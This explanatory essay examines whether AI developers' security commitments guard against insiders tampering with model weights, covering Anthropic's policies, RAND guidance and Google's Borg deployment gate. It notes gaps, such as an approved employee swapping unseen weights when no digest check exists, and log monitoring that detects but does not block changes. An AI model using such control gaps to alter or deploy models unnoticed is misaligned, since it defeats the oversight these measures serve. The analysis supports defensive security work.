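The coworker in this arrangement approves a person's access, not a particular version of a model, so during an approved hour the employee could replace the weights with a file the coworker has never seen, unless a gate also checks the digest. Anthropic's proposal also recommends SLSA, whose provenance records could provide that check. The proposal describes producing and deploying a model as almost identical to building and deploying software. Chaudhuri and colleagues are less optimistic, pointing out that training is often a series of improvised steps and that some training tools let people add data or code to a run already in progress.

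Later security commitments covered fewer insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, quotes a clause from ASL-3, a set of protections that Anthropic adopted for its more capable models. In the clause, Anthropic commits to controls on "basic" insider risk, which comes from people who have no access to the systems that process weights. The standard excludes anyone who has such access or can request it for a limited time, although these people are best placed to change a model.

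Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective July) commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. It also sets out a plan to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for signs of misbehaviour by insiders, including AI systems. Logs can expose an unapproved change, but they don't block it as a gate does.

The policy's strongest language on insiders is in its industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. For AI that can automate AI research, the policy recommends controls or monitoring that would restrain every employee, including the chief executive, and it mentions unauthorised modification of models as a danger. It also recommends security roughly equal to SL4, the fourth of five levels in RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights from theft.

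At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer have to approve each risk report, and they decide on any deployment plans that follow from it. In some cases the board and a separate trust also have to approve the report. This is multi-party approval of a risk assessment, so a deployment gate would still have to verify that the weights in production are the ones assessed in the report.

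OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to storage containing model weights required approval from several people and expired after a set time. Google DeepMind's and xAI's 2025 safety frameworks also treat security mainly as preventing theft. Google's Borg gate is therefore the clearest public example of a large AI developer controlling deployment, although Google built it for software in general.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists six controls for model weights in its deployment guidance, such as encryption, secure servers and access by role, and links all six to model theft. Restricting access by role would also reduce the number of people who can alter the weights, but encryption does little against an employee whose account is authorized to decrypt and replace them.

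Outsiders have verified very little of this. Anthropic's policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether they worked. The forum post challenges Anthropic's claims without an inspection of the company's systems. The description of the Borg gate comes from Google itself.

In a more useful test, an outside auditor would watch one authorised employee try to put a harmless, specially marked model into production alone. Published results of such a test are hard to find for any of these companies.
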